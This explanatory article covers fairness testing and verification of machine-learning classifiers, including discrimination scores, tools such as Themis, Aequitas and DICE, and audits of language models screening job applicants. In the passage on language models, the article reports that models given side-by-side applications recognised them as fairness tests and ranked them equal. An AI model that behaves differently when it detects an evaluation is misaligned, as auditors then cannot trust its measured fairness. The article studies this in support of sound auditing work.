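# Fairness testing and fairness verification for machine-learning classifiers

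## Classifiers, protected attributes and the properties that can be checked

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few classes. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, employers use them to screen job applications, and judges in several US states see risk scores from classifiers before sentencing. Most modern classifiers learn their rules from past data, so they can also learn past discrimination. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives the example of risk-scoring software in the US courts that wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

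Features are the facts that a classifier receives about a case. A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex, race or age, on which the decision should not depend. The input space is the set of all inputs the classifier could receive, whether or not they match any real person. It includes an eighteen-year-old with forty years of work experience if the input format permits that combination.

Fairness testing runs a classifier on chosen inputs to find or count violations of a fairness property. Fairness verification aims to establish, by proof or with a stated probability of error, that the property holds over a whole domain or population. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use "testing" only for methods that execute the code, which excludes formal proof. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal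 and Ferry (2026) make much the same distinction, but base it on the result. An audit searches for a witness, such as an input pair or a subgroup, that violates the property, while verification tries to prove that no witness exists in a given domain. Both require a specified fairness property, and the literature defines many.

### A loan rule with 200 inputs

For example, a lender's rule might take two features, income (a whole number from 0 to 99, in thousands) and sex (0 or 1). The rule approves everyone with an income of 50 or more, and also applicants with incomes from 45 to 49 if their sex is 1.

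The input space has 100 × 2 = 200 members. At an income of 47, the rule refuses the applicant of sex 0 and approves the applicant of sex 1, though nothing else distinguishes them. Those two inputs form a discriminatory pair: two inputs that are identical except in protected attributes and receive different decisions. Write x for the unprotected features, s for the protected ones and f for the classifier. Then (x, s) and (x, s′) form a discriminatory pair when

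f(x, s) ≠ f(x, s′).

The loan rule has five such pairs, one for each income from 45 to 49. They contain ten inputs, or 5% of the 200. This percentage is the causal discrimination score, which Galhotra and colleagues introduced together with a testing tool named Themis:

causal score = (number of inputs that belong to at least one discriminatory pair) ÷ (number of inputs).

"Causal" here refers only to the effect of an input on the program's output. A tester can run a controlled experiment on the program by changing the sex field, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the output changes. This doesn't show what causes what in the applicant's life. Galhotra and colleagues also use "discrimination" in a neutral sense, in which a program that tells cats from dogs discriminates too. Whether a given dependence is unfair is a separate question.

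The score can be calculated only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If income were a real number, there would be infinitely many inputs, and a tester would have to sort incomes into bins before calculating the fraction.

### Individual fairness, wide and narrow

Individual fairness is the family of properties that require similar individuals to receive similar treatment. The idea comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and their version is much broader than the absence of discriminatory pairs. They let the classifier be random: a function M sends each person x to a probability distribution Mx over outcomes. They also assume a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if, for every two people x and y,

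D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. For a yes-or-no decision, one standard choice of D is simply the gap between the two approval probabilities. Outcomes may differ, then, but only in proportion to the difference between the people.

Dwork's property is strict: it rules out any abrupt difference in the treatment of similar applicants, including discrimination by sex. Suppose a regulator decides that sex is irrelevant to lending and defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their incomes divided by 100. Applicants with incomes of 49 and 50 are 0.01 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most one percentage point. If both are of sex 0, the loan rule refuses one and approves the other, a gap of 100 points. Deleting the clause about sex would not help, because any hard cutoff fails in the same way. A lottery that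 approves each applicant with probability income/100 would pass, because the difference between two applicants' chances would equal the distance between them.

This property depends on the choice of the distance d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organization proposing it in public.

There is an easy way out, which is to set d to 0 for two people who differ only in protected attributes and to 1 for everyone else. The condition then demands identical treatment within each such pair and nothing at all between other people. What remains is the simplest form of individual fairness, that no discriminatory pair exists:

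for all x and all s, s′: f(x, s) = f(x, s′).

Much of the literature on testing and verification calls this narrower property "individual fairness", including *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025). Chen and colleagues prefer "causal fairness". A reader who sees a claim that a network "satisfies individual fairness" should check which property is meant, because a classifier that only applies an income cutoff satisfies the narrow property but fails the wide one under the distance above.

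A tolerance version lies between the two. For a chosen radius ε and slack τ, it requires that any two inputs within distance ε of each other get outputs that differ by at most τ. This version suits verifiers because it resembles robustness, the property that a small change to an input does not change the output.

Fairness properties differ in scope as well as strictness. Zhang and Sun distinguish local individual fairness, which concerns one input or its surroundings, from global individual fairness, which covers the entire input space. The loan rule is locally fair to an applicant with an income of 30, because it refuses that applicant regardless of sex. It is globally unfair because its decision depends on sex at the five incomes from 45 to 49. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) defines the property on any chosen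 subset of the input space, so a lender could promise equal treatment to, for example, all customers above a certain salary. For the loan rule, such a promise holds at incomes of 50 and up, and also at 44 and below.

### Group fairness

Group fairness is the family of properties that compare rates between groups. Among the 100 inputs with sex 0 the loan rule approves 50, and among the 100 with sex 1 it approves 55. The approval rates are 50% and 55%, and the group score is the gap between the highest and the lowest rate:

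group score = max over s of P[f = 1 | s] − min over s of P[f = 1 | s].

Here the gap is 5 percentage points. Demographic parity (or statistical parity) requires this gap to be zero. A checker usually allows some slack, either in the difference between the two rates or in their ratio, which for the loan rule is 50/55, or about 0.91.

Two other group properties also depend on whether applicants would repay the loan. Suppose that applicants on 48 or more would repay and that everyone below would default. Equal opportunity compares the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. Equalized odds makes the same comparison and a separate one among those who would default.

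| Property | Rate that must match across groups | Sex 0 | Sex 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approvals among all applicants | 50% | 55% |
| Equal opportunity | approvals among those who would repay | 96.2% | 100% |
| Equalized odds | the rate above, and approvals among those who would default | 96.2% and 0% | 100% and 6.25% |

The loan rule fails all three. Checking equal opportunity or equalized odds requires the true outcomes, and a lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Calzavara and colleagues work with discriminatory pairs instead, partly because finding them does not require outcome labels.

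The probability P in these formulas depends on a population model, an assumed probability distribution over the people the classifier will judge. Counting each of the 200 inputs once assumes that every income from 0 to 99 is equally common in both sexes, which is not true of any real population. The same classifier can have different group rates in different populations. If every applicant earned 60 or more, the loan rule would approve all of them and the gap would disappear, but if every applicant earned between 45 and 49, it would approve every applicant of sex 1 and none of sex 0.

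### How the two scores are related

Both scores are 5% for the loan rule, but this is a coincidence. Suppose the rule still favors sex 1 at incomes from 45 to 49, but now refuses applicants of sex 1 at incomes from 50 to 54, where it still approves sex 0. It then approves 50 of the 100 inputs with sex 0 and 50 of the 100 with sex 1 (five from 45 to 49, and 45 from 55 upward), so the group score is zero. But there are now ten discriminatory pairs, and the causal score has doubled to 10%. The group score is zero because the advantage for sex 1 at the lower incomes cancels out the disadvantage at the higher ones.

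A little algebra covers every case of this kind. Let A be the share of unprotected profiles at which a rule favors sex 1, and B the share at which it favors sex 0. Over the full input space,

causal score = A + B, and group score = |A − B|.

The original loan rule has A = 5% and B = 0, and the altered rule has A = B = 5%. The group score, |A − B|, cannot exceed the causal score, A + B. The argument also works with more than two groups, because the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates is at most the share of profiles on which those two groups' outcomes differ. Galhotra and colleagues prove the same inequality.

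They also found cancellation in practice. One of their subjects was a decision tree, a classifier that asks a sequence of threshold questions, whose training method aims to avoid gender discrimination on US census data. Its group score for gender was 0.52% and its causal score 11.27%. Put into the formulas above, those numbers mean that the tree favored one sex on roughly 5.9% of profiles and the other on roughly 5.4%. A method that pushes group rates together can leave this sort of thing behind, or even create it. (A few rows in the same results have the group score above the causal one, for instance 8.90% against 7.20%. The theorem forbids that for exact values, but both figures are estimates from random samples, so sampling error is the likely explanation.)

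The inequality depends on the full input space, where each sex comes with every income equally often. Real populations are not like that, so the inequality can fail in them. A second rule, the postcode rule, receives an applicant's postcode, North or South, and their ethnicity, 0 or 1. It approves everyone from North and refuses everyone from South. Changing the ethnicity field never changes the output, so no discriminatory pair can exist and the causal score is zero. Over the four possible inputs, the rule approves 50% of each ethnic group, so the group score is also zero. Now suppose that 80% of group 1 live in North but only 20% of group 0 do. The rule then approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, which makes the group score 60 points, while the causal score is still zero.

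Galhotra and colleagues use the term "apparent discrimination" for scores measured on part of the input space. They give the example of Amazon's software, which in 2016 chose the areas that would get free same-day delivery. It did not consider race explicitly, but it left out minority neighborhoods, often when every surrounding neighborhood was included. Dwork and colleagues discuss an older example, redlining, which is the practice of denying or limiting financial services to particular neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. They class it as a form of redundant encoding, in which other features carry the protected attribute, so deleting the attribute itself achieves little. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) similarly argues that it is too permissive to treat people as similar whenever their unprotected features match, because a zip code can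 correlate strongly with ethnicity.

The postcode rule can violate two of the individual properties, Dwork's definition and counterfactual fairness. Under Dwork's definition, a distance that ignores address puts two applicants with the same finances at distance zero, so the rule fails if one lives in North and the other in South. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with every feature that depends causally on group membership allowed to change too. If ethnicity influences where people live, the counterfactual applicant may have a different postcode and get a different decision. Chen and colleagues list as a drawback of counterfactual fairness that someone has to know the causal relationships. Dwork's definition has the drawback that someone has to choose the distance.

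### What a test can miss and a proof can overstate

The loan rule has only 200 possible inputs, so running them all and comparing the pairs settles the question. This is impractical for larger classifiers. The German credit data, a standard benchmark in this field, describe each person by 20 features. If each feature took only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a machine that ran a million of them per second would need about three million years.

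Testers sample or search the inputs, so they get an under-approximation of the violations and may find none. Say a tester picks 20 of the 100 incomes at random and runs the loan rule on both sexes at each. The chance of missing all five bad incomes is about 32%. A discriminatory pair is conclusive once found, since anyone can rerun the two inputs, but finding none proves little. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...". He was overstating on purpose. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts, he allows in the same essay that trying every input of a finite set does amount to a proof, and the loan rule has a finite set of inputs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) calls it information-theoretically impossible to guarantee Dwork's wider property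 for all pairs with a sampling-based approach.

Proof methods tend to err in the opposite direction. They reason about whole regions instead of checking inputs one at a time, so they can flag a whole region when only some of its inputs are discriminatory. For example, a method might split income into ranges of ten and compute which decisions the loan rule can produce in each range for either sex. From 50 to 59 the only possible decision is approval, so the range cannot contain a discriminatory pair, and the method clears it. From 40 to 49 both decisions are possible, so the method cannot rule out a pair and flags all 20 inputs. Ten of them do belong to pairs, but the rule refuses the other ten, with incomes from 40 to 44, regardless of sex, so their flags are false alarms.

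This is an over-approximation: the flagged set contains every input that suffers discrimination and perhaps some that do not. Calzavara and colleagues' verifier for decision trees uses such a set. It computes boxes that together cover every input in a discriminatory pair, so no input outside the boxes can belong to such a pair. A flag alone is weak evidence of discrimination, though. The range-of-ten method, for example, would again flag the range from 40 to 49 for a rule that approves everyone aged 45 or over and ignores sex, although that rule has no discriminatory pair.

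A verifier is a program that attempts proofs of this kind. It may return a certificate, which states the property proved and the inputs it covers, or a counterexample, which is an input or pair of inputs at which the property fails. Otherwise it stops without an answer, often because time has run out.

A sound verifier never certifies a property that is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a certificate or a counterexample. The range-of-ten method is sound but not complete, since on the range from 40 to 49 it can only shrug. It becomes complete if it keeps halving each flagged range until single incomes remain, at which point it has turned into brute force for the awkward part of the input space. Verifiers for neural networks face the same bargain on a much larger scale, with coarse regions that are cheap and indecisive and fine ones that are exact and slow.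 (Usage varies here as well. When Calzavara and colleagues call their analysis complete, they mean that the conditions it generates can eventually describe every input on which the classifier is fair.)

Zhang and Sun state that a certificate from a sound verifier is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. A sound verifier may fail to certify a network that has no discriminatory pair, so an undecided result is not evidence of discrimination.

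## Testing by random sampling

Testing ordinary software requires an oracle, a way of knowing whether an output is correct. To test a tax program, for example, someone has to work out the right tax for each test case independently. Loan decisions have no agreed correct answers, because reasonable lenders disagree about who should get credit. A test for discriminatory pairs doesn't need them, because the classifier fails if a change of sex alone changes the decision, whichever decision was right. Galhotra and colleagues point out that comparing the two decisions serves as the oracle, so a computer can both generate the tests and check the results.

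Not every fairness property is so convenient to test, since different definitions can need different oracles, as Chen and colleagues note.

### Matched job applications

Social scientists used the same comparison to test employers long before anyone applied it to software. British researchers were sending out matched job applications by 1970. In the best-known American experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each employer typically received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each kind, chosen at random, had a distinctively Black name. Résumés with White names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black names.

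Earlier American studies had sent pairs of actors to job interviews. But no two actors are identical, and these knew the purpose of the study, so they could bias the result without meaning to. Résumés avoid both problems and cost much less, so samples can be larger. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap varied a good deal from company to company. This is the cancellation problem again, since a preference for men at some companies can offset a preference for women at others.

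Résumé experiments compare averages over many applications because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. They therefore can't show what one employer would have done with one applicant under another name. If a classifier keeps no memory between queries, the tester can submit the same application under both names and see both decisions.

### How Themis works

Themis automates this comparison for any program that it can run. The user supplies the program, a confidence level, an acceptable margin of error ε and an input schema, which lists the features and the values each can take. To estimate the causal discrimination score for a chosen set of protected attributes, Themis repeats the following steps:

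1. It draws an input at random from the schema and runs the program on it.
2. It runs the program on the inputs that differ from the first only in protected attributes, until one of them gets a different decision or none is left.
3. If it finds a different decision, it counts the first input as a violation.
4. It updates p, the proportion of violations among the r inputs drawn so far.
5. Once r has passed a minimum, it computes the margin of error and stops if the margin is below ε.

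The margin of error is

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/r),

where z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%).

On the loan rule, about one draw in 20 counts as a violation, so p is near 5%. With a confidence level of 99% and ε = 0.05, the stopping condition holds after about 127 draws. The worst case at the same settings is p = 50%, which takes 664 draws.

Neither number depends on the size of the input space, which is the main appeal of sampling. 664 draws are enough for 200 possible inputs or for 10¹⁵. But a margin of five points is too coarse to distinguish the loan rule's 5% from a score close to zero. Narrowing the margin to half a point multiplies the number of draws by 100, to about 12,600.

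Themis estimates the group score similarly. It fixes sex at 0, draws the other features at random and tracks the approval rate until the margin of error is small enough. It then does the same for sex 1 and subtracts the lower rate from the higher. It also caches every decision, because the same input can be used for both scores and for several sets of attributes.

A user who doesn't know which features to check can have Themis search for every set of features whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 75%. With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets. Themis starts with single features, moves on to larger sets, and skips any set that contains one already above the threshold. The skipped sets must also exceed the threshold, because adding a feature to a set never lowers the score. For example, if changing race alone flips a decision, a tester who may change race, sex or both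 can still flip it. Galhotra and colleagues prove this property, called monotonicity, for both scores.

### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 instances of eight systems, where an instance is one system trained on one dataset with one configuration. Four of the systems came from published research on avoiding discrimination and accounted for 12 of the instances. The other four were standard learning methods not designed to avoid it. The instances trained on census data predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and those trained on German credit data predict whether a person is a good credit risk.

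The decision tree with the hidden gender discrimination was designed in that instance to reduce only gender discrimination. Its causal score was 11.27% for gender and a much worse 38.40% for race. A naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic method) trained to reduce race discrimination scored 0.08% for race but 34.50% for gender. The standard methods mostly discriminated less than the systems designed to be fair, with logistic regression as the exception. Eight systems and two datasets are weak evidence about fair learning methods in general, but they show that suppressing one kind of discrimination can leave a great deal of another.

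Scores rose further when Themis could change several attributes at once. For the same decision tree, the score was 52.5% for gender and race together, and 77.2% with marital status added. The highest score, 98.1%, was for country and race in another classifier, whose score for race alone was 0.05%. That classifier came from one of the standard methods, although the paper's abstract presents the 98% figure as a failure of techniques for removing discrimination.

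A score near 100% for a set of protected attributes with many possible values can come from a few odd combinations, because an input counts as a violation if any other combination of those attributes changes the decision. For example, if the protected attributes are country, with 40 values, and race, with five, each set of unprotected values comes in 200 versions. All 200 count as violations if the classifier treats just one of them differently, because each of the others forms a discriminatory pair with it.

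Pruning reduced the number of tests in the 75% search by an average factor of 148 for the causal score and 2,849 for the group score, at 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. A few very large reductions dominate these averages. The geometric means are 26 and 151, and for two of the census instances pruning shortened the causal search by a factor of only 1.2. Pruning works best on programs that discriminate heavily, because small sets then cross the threshold early, so programs with little discrimination take more tests to search.

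### What a clean result means

A tester who picks 20 different incomes has, as calculated earlier, a 32% chance of missing every violation of the loan rule. Themis can draw the same input twice, which makes the chance slightly higher:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The useful question after a clean result is how high the violation rate could still be. If a share v of the inputs are violations, n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which this probability falls to 5%:

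v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect. In one of their examples, none of seven patients had hearing loss, which is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the true rate is below 31%. They warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

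A low violation rate can still mean a very large number of violations. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses a dataset called KDD, which has 19 features and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs. The table applies the exact bound to an input space of that size.

| Random inputs drawn, no violation found | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations that could remain |
|---|---|---|
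| 20 | 13.9% | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |

More sampling cannot rule out discrimination entirely. Excluding even a single discriminatory pair at 95% confidence would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ draws, more than the number of inputs, so testing every input would take less computation. Random sampling measures common violations well but is poor at finding rare ones, so later methods steer the search toward likely violations.

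Themis's own margin formula fails in exactly this case. If no violation has turned up, p is zero, and

margin = z × √(0 × 1/r) = 0

for every r. The stopping condition then holds as soon as the minimum number of draws is over. Themis reports a score of 0 with a margin of 0, as though it had tried every input. If the minimum were 20 draws, this would happen in 36% of tests of the loan rule.

The formula relies on a normal approximation and estimates the variability of the results from the sample. When every result is the same, that estimate is zero, and so is the width of the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize the same formula in evaluations of language models, where a model may get every question right, and call the zero-width interval "clearly not right". They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is also approximate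 but remains sensible when the observed count is zero. They find the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for everyday use. For a claim of fairness, though, some extra width is acceptable, because the coverage of an exact bound is never below its stated confidence level. When the sample contains no violations, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the formula used for the table.

The exact bound holds only if the tester fixes n in advance, whereas Themis checks after every draw whether to stop. Later methods let a tester stop early and still give a formal error guarantee. The exact bound also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. The loan rule, for example, has a violation rate of 5% over the full input space but 50% among customers whose incomes are spread evenly between 40 and 49. Themis can score a user-supplied sample of realistic applicants, but it attaches no confidence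 level to the score because it cannot check that the sample is representative.

### Language models that screen applicants

Themis requires the ability to run the program but not access to its internals. The same kind of test therefore works on a large language model that the tester can reach only through a company's paid interface, without the model's weights or training data.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and, for one candidate at a time, answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

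The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, although two of those nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for testing many models. The average gaps don't show how many pairs received different decisions, so the counts of those pairs add information.

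| Model and release | "Yes" to the White name only | "Yes" to the Black name only | Pairs with different decisions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 points, favoring White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 points, favoring Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 points, not significant |
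| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14 points, not significant |
| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 points, favoring Black names |

As with the causal and group scores, the share of pairs with different decisions is A + B and the average gap is |A − B|. GPT-5.4-mini shows almost no average gap, yet it gave different answers to more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The significance test that Gao and colleagues use, McNemar's test, can't detect this. With b pairs favoring one group and c favoring the other, its statistic is

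(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5-turbo scores about 186 and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.6, because the test asks only whether the differences lean one way.

The 7.4% should not be read as a causal discrimination score, however, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some of those pairs may differ by chance. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's answers, to zero and treat the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that temperature zero does not guarantee deterministic answers. Random variation adds to b and c about equally, so it inflates the count of differing pairs but leaves the average gap roughly unchanged.

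The remedy is to repeat queries without changing the name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly a million résumé summaries by four models, ran every combination of name, résumé and job posting twice and used the difference between the two runs as a baseline for noise. The wording of the summaries varied slightly more between names than between repeated runs, so the names had a small effect.

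Vohra and Ravikiran also show that the format of the test matters. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases. When the models were given four applications side by side, identical except for names suggesting different races, they ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They never described an application submitted on its own that way, so a tester learns more by submitting the two members of a pair separately.

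None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black names fared an estimated 0.2 points worse than White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better. This part of the study could reliably detect only gaps of about half a point or more. Vohra and Ravikiran caution against treating their result as a certificate of fairness.

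## Guided search for discriminatory pairs

For most randomly sampled inputs, the protected attribute makes no difference to the classifier's output. In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) tried random sampling on six classifiers that predict income from US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Only 0.18% of random inputs were violations for an ordinary support vector machine. The highest share was 8.34%, for a random forest.

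Violations also tend to lie close together. Most classifiers calculate a score and approve everyone above a threshold. Write g(x, s) for the score minus the threshold, so that a positive value means approval. If (x, 0) and (x, 1) form a discriminatory pair, one value is positive and the other is not, and therefore

|g(x, 0)| ≤ |g(x, 1) − g(x, 0)|.

Changing an applicant's sex can flip the decision only if it changes the score by at least the score's distance from the threshold. When the effect of sex on the score is small, all the violations lie near the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the decision changes. For example, the loan rule's five bad incomes are exactly those between its cutoffs for the two sexes.

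Guided search looks for discriminatory pairs near the classifier's decision boundary, or near violations it has already found. It accounts for much of the research on fairness testing, a young field in which Chen and colleagues found that 89% of publications had appeared since 2019.

### Aequitas

Udeshi and colleagues' tool, Aequitas, needs only the ability to run the classifier. It works in two phases, and most later tools have kept that design. The global phase draws random inputs, as Themis does, and keeps the violations. The local phase then starts from each of these hits and repeats three steps:

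1. It picks one unprotected feature and raises or lowers it by 1.
2. It runs the changed input with every combination of protected values and saves it if the decisions differ.
3. It continues from the changed input, whether or not that was a hit.

On the loan rule, a random draw has a 5% chance of finding a violation. But once the global phase has found an income of 47, the first local step leads to 46 or 48, both of which are violations.

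Aequitas comes in three versions. The simplest randomly chooses which feature to change and in which direction. The semi-directed version learns which directions work, so if lowering someone's working hours produces a discriminatory pair, it becomes slightly more likely to lower them again. The fully directed version also learns which features are worth changing. On the neural network, one of the six classifiers tested, it found 10,000 discriminatory pairs in 208 seconds, while random sampling took 6,157 seconds.

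The local phase works because a small change to an input rarely changes a classifier's output much, so the neighbors of a violation are often violations too. The global phase is still random, however. If only one input in a million is a violation, Aequitas needs about a million draws to find the first one and start the local phase.

### Following the gradient

A tester who has a neural network's weights can do better than random draws by computing the gradient, which shows how fast the output changes with each feature. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this in a tool called ADF, described in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*. ADF clusters the training data and takes starting points from each cluster, so that the search covers different kinds of people. In the global phase, it compares the gradients for an input and for a copy that differs only in the protected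 value. It then changes the features that push both toward the decision boundary, until the two fall on opposite sides. In the local phase, it starts from the discriminatory pairs it has found and changes the features with the least influence on the output, so that the new pairs are likely to be discriminatory too.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang present EIDIG in *Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search*. EIDIG keeps this design but needs less computation. It uses the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of its training error, adds momentum from earlier steps, and recalculates the gradient less often. The paper reports 19% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and a speedup of 121%.

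Gradients can fail to guide the search when a network is very confident, because small changes to the input then barely move the output and the gradient is close to zero. *NeuronFair* (2021) instead identifies the neurons that respond most differently to the two members of a pair and follows the gradients of those neurons. It also extends to images and speech, which have no field for sex that a tester could change.

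ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair need the classifier's weights and were designed for neural networks, so they don't apply directly to a random forest. *MAFT* (2024) avoids the need for weights by estimating the gradient from queries alone. It matched EIDIG and clearly beat ADF. MAFT does require a classifier that returns a score, since a yes-or-no output rarely changes after a tiny change to the input. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) also uses only queries. It fits decision trees that approximate the classifier and draws its test cases from paths through those trees. Other query-only tools use explanations of individual decisions to choose where to search.

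### Measuring discrimination in bits

All these tools treat a violation as a yes-or-no matter. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, measure its severity instead. Their tool, DICE, which also needs the weights, takes one set of unprotected features and runs it with all m combinations of protected values. It then sorts the m scores into k groups of nearly equal scores. With nᵢ for the size of group i, it calculates two measures:

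min-entropy measure = log₂ k

Shannon measure = log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ/m) × log₂ nᵢ.

Both measures estimate how many bits of protected information affect the score. Suppose there are two sexes, two races and four age bands, which makes 16 versions of each person. If all 16 get the same score, both measures are zero. If the score depends only on the age band, the versions form four groups of four, each with its own score, and both measures are 2 bits. If the groups have sizes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the Shannon measure falls to 1.875 bits while the min-entropy measure rises to 2.32. The two measures can therefore rank people differently by how much discrimination they suffer. DICE guides its search by the number of groups, which determines the min-entropy measure.

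The number of groups can increase long before any decision flips, which gives the search a gradual signal to follow. But a high number doesn't prove that a discriminatory pair exists, because sixteen different scores can all be above the approval threshold.

Developers can also use the measure to decide which inputs to look at first. In an hour on a network trained on census data, DICE generated about 230,000 test inputs, of which only about six reached the highest severity. DICE can also force single neurons on or off to see which ones affect the measure. Switching off one neuron in the second layer reduced the average number of groups from 22.7 to 18.2 and the network's accuracy from 88% to 85%.

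Monjezi and colleagues ran four tools on the same census network for 15 minutes each, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Tool | Access needed | Discriminatory inputs found | Share of local tests that were hits | Time to find 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | queries | 10,400 | 10.3% | 88.5 s |
| ADF | weights | 18,200 | 18.3% | 52.1 s |
| NeuronFair | weights | 21,600 | 19.5% | 38.8 s |
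| DICE | weights | 79,000 | 74.0% | 9.8 s |

In the comparison run by DICE's developers, the gaps between the older tools are smaller than those tools' own papers suggest. The journal version of the ADF paper, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), reports 24 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas on tabular data, but here the ratio is less than two. NeuronFair's lead over ADF disappears across the full set of networks and attributes, where on average 29.6% of its local tests found discrimination, against 33.0% for ADF. DICE's lead may also depend on the set-up, since its developers chose it.

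### Why the number found is not a violation rate

The four tools in the table searched the same network, so the network's violation rate was the same for each. But the share of local tests that were hits ranged from 10% to 74%, because that share measures how well each tool searches.

The violation rate is a property of the classifier. It is the same measure as the causal discrimination score, and estimating it requires random sampling. Udeshi and colleagues estimated it separately for their six classifiers by repeatedly drawing large random samples and averaging the results.

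| Classifier | Estimated violation rate | Hits among random inputs | Hits among fully directed Aequitas inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.86% | 3.45% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.33% | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.35% | 2.9% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 8.34% | 35.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.49% | 6.7% |
| Random forest and decision tree combined | 7.73% | 8.23% | 37.9% |

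Random hits track the violation rate closely, but directed hits don't even preserve the order. Judged by the last column, the classifier designed to be fair is by far the worst of the six, with twice the random forest's share of hits. Its violation rate is in fact less than half the random forest's. (It is still about 12 times that of the ordinary support vector machine, which is an awkward result for a method designed to be fair.)

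In the loan rule example, most of the search's hit rate comes from having started next to a violation. Suppose the search finds the violation at 47 and then tries every income from 44 to 50. Five of those seven incomes are violations, a hit rate of 71%. If the lender extends the preference for sex 1 down to an income of 40, the violation rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but the hit rate of the same search rises only to 86%, or six out of seven.

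In principle, a tester could correct for this by giving less weight to the inputs that the search was more likely to try. That requires knowing the probability of trying each input, which is hard to work out when the search uses every result to choose what to try next.

Raw counts may also include repeats. For the support vector machine designed to be fair, Aequitas generated 357,375 inputs, of which 70.3%, or about 251,000, were hits. But Udeshi and colleagues put the size of the input space at a million, and 3.86% of a million is only 38,600. Unless the million is a very rough figure, the search must have counted many inputs more than once.

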